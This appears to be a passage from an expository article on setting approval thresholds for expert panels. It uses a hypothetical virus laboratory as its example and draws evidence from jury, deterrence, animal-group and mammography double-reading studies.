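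In the paper's example, nine judges are each right two thirds of the time. The organisation has a κ of 1 and so wants five approvals, while the judges have a κ of 1/16 and would be satisfied with three. If the organisation requires five, a judge with an unfavourable impression decides the outcome only when exactly four others approve, and the likelihood ratio is then 1/2. That is below the organisation's κ but well above the judge's, so the judge has a reason to approve despite that impression.

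| Rule | How judges vote | Organisation's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more approvals | honestly (not an equilibrium) | 0.29 |
| Five or more approvals | in equilibrium | 0.93 |
| Three or more approvals | honestly | 0.63 |
| Five to eight approvals, and 96% of the time with four | honestly | 0.41 |

The last rule, which rejects a proposal that all nine judges approve, is the best one for these values. A judge tempted to approve against their own evidence now risks casting the ninth approval, which would block the proposal when the other judges' votes support it most strongly. Judges with favourable impressions still do better by approving, because their vote is more likely to be one the proposal needs than to be the ninth. Kattwinkel and Winter connect this to the Talmudic rule against unanimous convictions. Gunn and colleagues had explained that rule by shared error, but here the judges'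 errors are independent.

Such a rule is hard to keep to, because the organisation must reject proposals when the evidence for them is strongest. It is also unnecessary when the disagreement is mild. Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the best rule must reject some high counts only when the organisation is sufficiently demanding and consulting the judges is worthwhile at all. If the virus laboratory has a κ of 100 and its judges act on a κ of 10, the best rule lets a proposal go ahead with six or seven approvals. With five approvals, a lottery lets it go ahead 47% of the time. The loss under this rule is 0.53. Persuading the judges to accept the laboratory's κ would reduce the loss to 0.46 and remove the need for a lottery.

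### Outsiders who know the rule

People outside the panel may respond to its threshold too. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies an imagined alliance that owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. The alliance's voting rule is public. An attacker who gains B if nobody retaliates, and loses C if the alliance does, will attack only if

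chance of retaliation < B ÷ (B + C)

A high threshold protects the alliance from retaliating after a false alarm, but it also makes an attack more attractive. In one of Aambø's cases, each of four members votes to retaliate 85% of the time after a real attack and 5% of the time after a false alarm:

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm | An attack pays only if B is more than |
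|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% | 18.5% | 2,000 × C |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 82 × C |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 8 × C |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% | 1.1 × C |

Aambø compares seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 sets of error rates. Equal votes separate real attacks from false alarms best on average, and leaving the decision to one country does worst. Two votes out of four is usually the best threshold. With that threshold, the alliance retaliates after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one case in which members do little better than guessing.

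That threshold depends on Aambø's scoring method, which subtracts the rate of false retaliation from the rate of true retaliation. This treats the two errors as equally important, as if κ were 1. For an alliance with nuclear weapons, a 12% chance of retaliating after a false alarm would be intolerable. The model also assumes that members vote honestly and independently, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in a real alliance.

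The attacker's response matters for other panels because it makes the prior depend on k. Suppose half of all harmful virus proposals come from applicants who know the danger and want approval anyway. Suppose also that approval is worth 100 times the effort of preparing a proposal, so they apply only if the chance of approval is above 1%. Under a majority rule, a bad proposal passes 3.3% of the time, so they apply. If the laboratory requires five approvals, the chance is 0.47%, so they don't apply.

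The prior odds of harm then fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, and κ falls from 100 to 50. Five approvals are now best, with a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.44 for six. A laboratory that measured the prior while using a majority rule would have chosen six and blocked good experiments to guard against harmful proposals that were no longer being submitted.

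## Testing a threshold against recorded judgments

The calculations so far assume that the judges' approval rates are known. In practice, having the judges vote on cases with known outcomes measures these rates and shows how each threshold would have performed on those cases.

### How to run the test

1. Gather good and bad cases that resemble the proposals the panel will decide. Each judge votes on every case alone, before any discussion and without knowing the outcome.
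2. Divide the cases at random into two halves, with the same proportion of bad cases in each.
3. In the first half, for each k from 1 to N, count the share of bad cases that got at least k approvals (F) and the share of good cases that got fewer (M). Choose the k with the lowest loss, κF + M.
4. Apply that k to the second half, and use the loss there to estimate how the rule will perform.

The second half is necessary because the threshold that did best on the first half may have done so partly by luck. κ should come from real proposals, since a test set usually contains a much higher share of bad cases than everyday work does. The judges should also know which voting rule applies, because people may vote differently under a unanimity rule, as they did in the jury experiment.

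When κ is high, counting errors in a short record can be badly misleading. Suppose the virus laboratory has 100 known-bad cases, 50 in each half. A five-vote rule lets through 0.47% of bad cases, so it has a 79% chance of producing no false go-ahead in the first half. Its measured loss is then about 0.15, compared with 0.42 for a six-vote rule, but its true loss is 0.62, compared with 0.46 for six votes. The second half also has a 79% chance of missing the problem. A simple majority has an 18% chance of making no such error in the first half, which would give it a measured loss of about 0.03 instead of 3.37.

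The laboratory can instead estimate the approval rates and calculate F from them. Seven judges voting on fifty bad cases give 350 votes, which is enough to estimate p_B to within about four percentage points if the judges' errors are independent. Shared errors would make the calculated F too low, so it is best to use both methods.

### Experiments with human groups

Sorkin, Hays and West (2001), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making*, compared the performance of real groups in a visual detection task with the predictions of signal detection theory. Their model predicts a group's performance from its size, its members' skill, the correlation between their judgments and the majority required. The groups performed much as predicted, but their efficiency, meaning how close they came to the statistically best group, fell as they grew. The researchers attributed this to members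 putting less effort into their own judgments, not to flaws in how the groups combined them. Approval rates measured on people working alone may therefore make a large panel look better than it is, so a laboratory should test its judges in a group of the size it plans to use.

Other experiments ask people to spot a danger, so a yes vote raises an alarm. *Bigger groups make better decisions* (Olson, 2013) describes one by Max Wolf and colleagues, in which participants voted secretly on whether a picture contained a predator, learned how the group had voted, and then voted again. The group's quorum was the share of yes votes in the first round that persuaded people to vote yes in the second.

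In the model behind the experiment, each member detects 60% of predators and raises a false alarm 30% of the time. With a quorum of 45%, a group of 65 would detect about 99% of predators and raise false alarms less than 1% of the time. With a quorum of 70%, the same group would miss about 95% of predators. A large group needs a quorum between its members' false alarm rate and their detection rate, as Marshall and colleagues also found. In the experiment, every group's quorum fell in that range.

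Olson concludes that humans seem to be adapted to use intermediate quorums. But the range is wide, and a group whose quorum falls inside it hasn't necessarily found the best threshold. In a group of seven with the model's rates, quorums of three and four are both inside the range. A quorum of three would detect 90% of predators with a false alarm rate of 35%, while a quorum of four would detect 71% with a false alarm rate of 13%.

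A follow-up experiment in 2014 tested whether people adapt their quorum to the quality of the votes. After participants had voted alone, the experimenters showed them votes from either a high-performing group, in which many members had detected the predator, or a low-performing one. Participants used a higher quorum when the votes came from the high-performing group. A higher quorum makes sense there because a few alarms are weak evidence of a predator if most people would normally have seen it. The participants adjusted in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount.

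Seeing other people's votes can also improve judgments. In *Self-organized flexible leadership promotes collective intelligence in human groups*, Kurvers, Wolf and colleagues (2015) showed 219 students in 11 groups a series of pictures, each containing 72 fish, for two seconds apiece. The students had to choose "escape" if at least five of the fish were sharks. They voted alone, then again while a running count of the votes appeared on the screen. The second votes were more accurate in all 11 groups.

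Students who were right in the first round tended to vote early in the second, while those who were wrong tended to wait. Changes of mind made up 6% of the first fifth of votes and 43% of the last fifth, and about nine in ten changes were corrections. In a few rounds, students who were wrong voted early and the group became less accurate. A panel may therefore gain from sharing opinions, but it should estimate its approval rates and correlations from first-round votes, before its judges influence one another.

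### Radiologists reading the same mammograms

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested thresholds on 182 mammograms whose true cancer status was known. They had 16,813 readings by 101 radiologists, each of whom had decided independently whether to recall the patient for more tests. For each random group of up to 15 radiologists, they used half the mammograms to set a threshold midway between the group's average rates of correct recalls and false alarms, then tested it on the other half. They repeated this procedure 2,500 times for each group size.

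Larger groups found more cancers, raised fewer false alarms, and did better than their best member. The quorum was more accurate overall than a simple majority, and weighting the votes by past performance was slightly better still. Wolf and colleagues also adjusted the quorum to favour either finding cancers or avoiding false alarms. The table compares their results for groups of five with a calculation for five independent readers who have the same average rates.

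| Who decides | Recalls among patients with cancer | Recalls among patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, on average | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Five, with the quorum set to find more cancers | 86.1% | about 34% |
| Five, with the quorum set to reduce false alarms | about 76% | 22.6% |
| Majority of five independent readers (calculated) | 90.9% | 21.4% |

The real groups did better than a single radiologist but much worse than the calculation predicted. One likely reason is that some cancers are hard for anyone to see, and some harmless features look suspicious to most radiologists.

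The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists. If the readers' errors had been independent, the false-alarm rate under majority voting would have kept falling, from about 15% with nine readers to 9% with 15. The point where gains level off depends on how many errors the judges share, so nine is no guide to the right size for other panels.

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined physicians' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. They also found that accuracy rose with group size, up to nine physicians, and that even pairs did better than individuals. Groups of nonspecialists did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

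However, groups do not always beat their best member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that pooled readings of spine images were more accurate than the average reader's, but more accurate than the best reader's only when the readers were similarly skilled. If one of the seven experts is known to be much better than the rest, the laboratory should compare the panel's loss with the loss from using that expert alone.

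### One reader, either reader or both

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, which makes it possible to compare k = 1 with k = 2 in practice. A reader who votes yes is raising an alarm. If either reader's concern is enough to recall a woman, k is 1 for the alarm but 2 for the all-clear, since either reader can veto treating her as healthy. A missed cancer then corresponds to a false go-ahead, and an unnecessary recall to a missed benefit.

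*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's opinion. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, and the second recalled another 612. The last row below is an estimate that assumes the second radiologist alone would have recalled as many women and found as many cancers as the first. The number of women recalled by both is then the sum of the two radiologists' recalls minus the number of women recalled by at least one of them, or 2 × 2,928 − 3,540 = 2,316.

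| Rule for recalling a woman | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader decides | 2,928 | 616 | 2,312 |
| Either reader is enough (k = 1) | 3,540 | 698 | 2,842 |
| Both readers must agree (k = 2, estimated) | 2,316 | 534 | 1,782 |

Recalling a woman when either reader recommends it, rather than only when both do, finds 164 more cancers but causes 1,060 more false alarms, or about 6.5 for each extra cancer. The either-reader rule is therefore better if missing a cancer is more than 6.5 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

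The two readers looked at the same images without seeing each other's opinions. If their false alarms had been independent and equally frequent, the second reader would have added about 2,260. The second reader actually added 530, so the two were mostly worried by the same harmless features.

Screening programmes can also let radiologists discuss their disagreements. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers 106,093 screens in the Netherlands. When two radiologists disagreed, they discussed the case and referred the woman if at least one of them still thought it necessary.

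| Rule for referral | Women referred | Cancers found | Share of all cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 | 63.9% |
| Two, after discussing disagreements | 1,448 | 528 | 68.6% |
| Either of two, without discussion | 1,473 | 530 | 68.8% |

Discussion avoided 25 referrals but missed two cancers that the either-reader rule would have found. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion but tried not to look before deciding, so some disagreements may never have been recorded.

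In another screening unit, discussion made a larger difference. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed 815 cases over two years in which the readers disagreed. After discussion, the unit recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers. It would have missed all 40 if recall had required both readers to flag a case independently. Under a rule requiring only one reader, the unit would also have recalled the other 503 women.

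A Spanish screening programme had two readers examine each mammogram and settled their disagreements by consensus or arbitration. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, this raised the share of cancers detected from 87.8% to 94.8%, while the recall rate rose only from 4.6% to 4.8%. A split vote on the virus panel could similarly prompt a closer look at the disputed evidence before the laboratory decides.

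### When there are few or no disasters to learn from

Several in every thousand women screened have cancer. Duijm and colleagues also followed women for about two years, which revealed many of the cancers the radiologists had missed. A panel that judges possible catastrophes gets much less information. Nobody learns whether a blocked action would have done harm, and if the panel approves a catastrophic one, it may not get another chance to improve its rule.

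This also rules out learning by trial and error. In the model from *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* (Kao, Miller and colleagues, 2014), groups learn from a reward or punishment after each of many decisions. They become almost as accurate as possible without knowing their own size or which cues mislead all their members at once. The students in the shark experiment also saw the correct answer after every round.

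Without many known outcomes, it is hard to estimate even one judge's p_B. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a judge approves 20% or 10% of bad actions, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The usual approximation for the number of known-bad cases is

[1.645 × (√(0.2 × 0.8) + √(0.1 × 0.9)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 133

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of the bell curve. An exact calculation gives about 135 cases. The laboratory would conclude that the rate is 10% if the judge approved 19 or fewer of them.

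If all seven judges have the same rate and make independent errors, about 20 cases would be enough, because each case supplies seven votes. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the seven provide only as much information as about 2.5 independent judges, and the laboratory would need more than 50 cases. To check the six-vote rule directly and be 95% confident that it lets through no more than one in 2,700 bad experiments, the laboratory would need about 8,000 known-bad cases with no false go-aheads.

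Knowing a judge's years of experience is a poor substitute for measuring the judge's accuracy. When reading alone, the eight Dutch radiologists each found between 51.5% and 75.0% of cancers. Those who referred more women found more cancers, but Duijm and colleagues found almost no correlation between a radiologist's years of experience and cancer detection rate.

A laboratory with no recorded outbreaks may have records of several near misses, such as escapes that it contained in time. Near misses are more common than disasters and may involve the same mistakes. But an experiment can have a near miss only if it went ahead, so under a six-vote rule, every bad experiment in the record would have had at least six approvals. Although the panel's true p_B is 0.2, the original votes on these experiments would show an approval rate of about 86%.

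To avoid this bias, the laboratory can ask new judges to vote on near misses mixed with ordinary proposals, giving them only the information available before each experiment. Some judges may recognise the cases. The sample would also lack the bad proposals that the original panel blocked. Those were probably easier to spot, so the new judges might look worse than they are.

The laboratory can construct as many bad cases as it has the resources to make by planting flaws in proposals. Some of the flaws should be in evidence that all seven judges use, such as the animal study. Otherwise the test could miss the errors most likely to mislead the whole panel at once.

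Judges may apply a different personal threshold in a test than in their ordinary work. In the mammogram test set that Wolf and colleagues used, radiologists recalled 33.6% of patients without cancer, while in the Dutch programme a single radiologist referred only about 0.8% of healthy women. American radiologists refer more women than Dutch ones, which explains some of the difference. But in an American study that Duijm and colleagues cite, the highest referral rate for any radiologist was 17.2%, still well below the rate in the test set.

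In the laboratory study *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, readers with no limit on recalls typically detected 80% of cancers and recalled 19% of cases without cancer. With a 10% limit on recalls, these figures fell to 55% and 5%. The medians imply a d′ of about 1.7 or 1.8 in both conditions, which is consistent with the readers mainly having raised their threshold for recall, although another measure of their accuracy fell.

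If a test only changes how strict the judges are, the panel can correct for it. Suppose the virus experts approve 60% of the good test proposals and 8% of the bad ones because they expect hidden flaws. Their d′ is then about 1.66. If they approve 80% of ordinary proposals, nearly all of which are good, the same d′ implies that they approve about 21% of the bad ones. This correction assumes that scores are bell-shaped and that invented dangers are as hard to spot as real ones. Judges may also take less care when they know that approving a test proposal cannot cause an outbreak, which would lower d′. Mixing test proposals unannounced into the panel's ordinary work reduces both the change in strictness and the loss of care, provided that someone removes them before any experiment begins.

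If p_B remains uncertain after all this, the laboratory can calculate the loss for a range of values. The next table keeps κ at 100 and p_G at 0.8, and assumes independent errors:

| Chance that a judge approves a bad action, p_B | Loss with five approvals | Loss with six | Loss with seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 3.03 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Requiring five approvals is best if p_B is 0.1, but much worse than refusing every experiment if p_B is 0.3. Requiring six is better than refusing them all at all three values. A laboratory that can't gather 135 bad cases could therefore still justify a six-vote rule if it had good evidence that p_B was no higher than 0.3 and that its judges' errors were close to independent.
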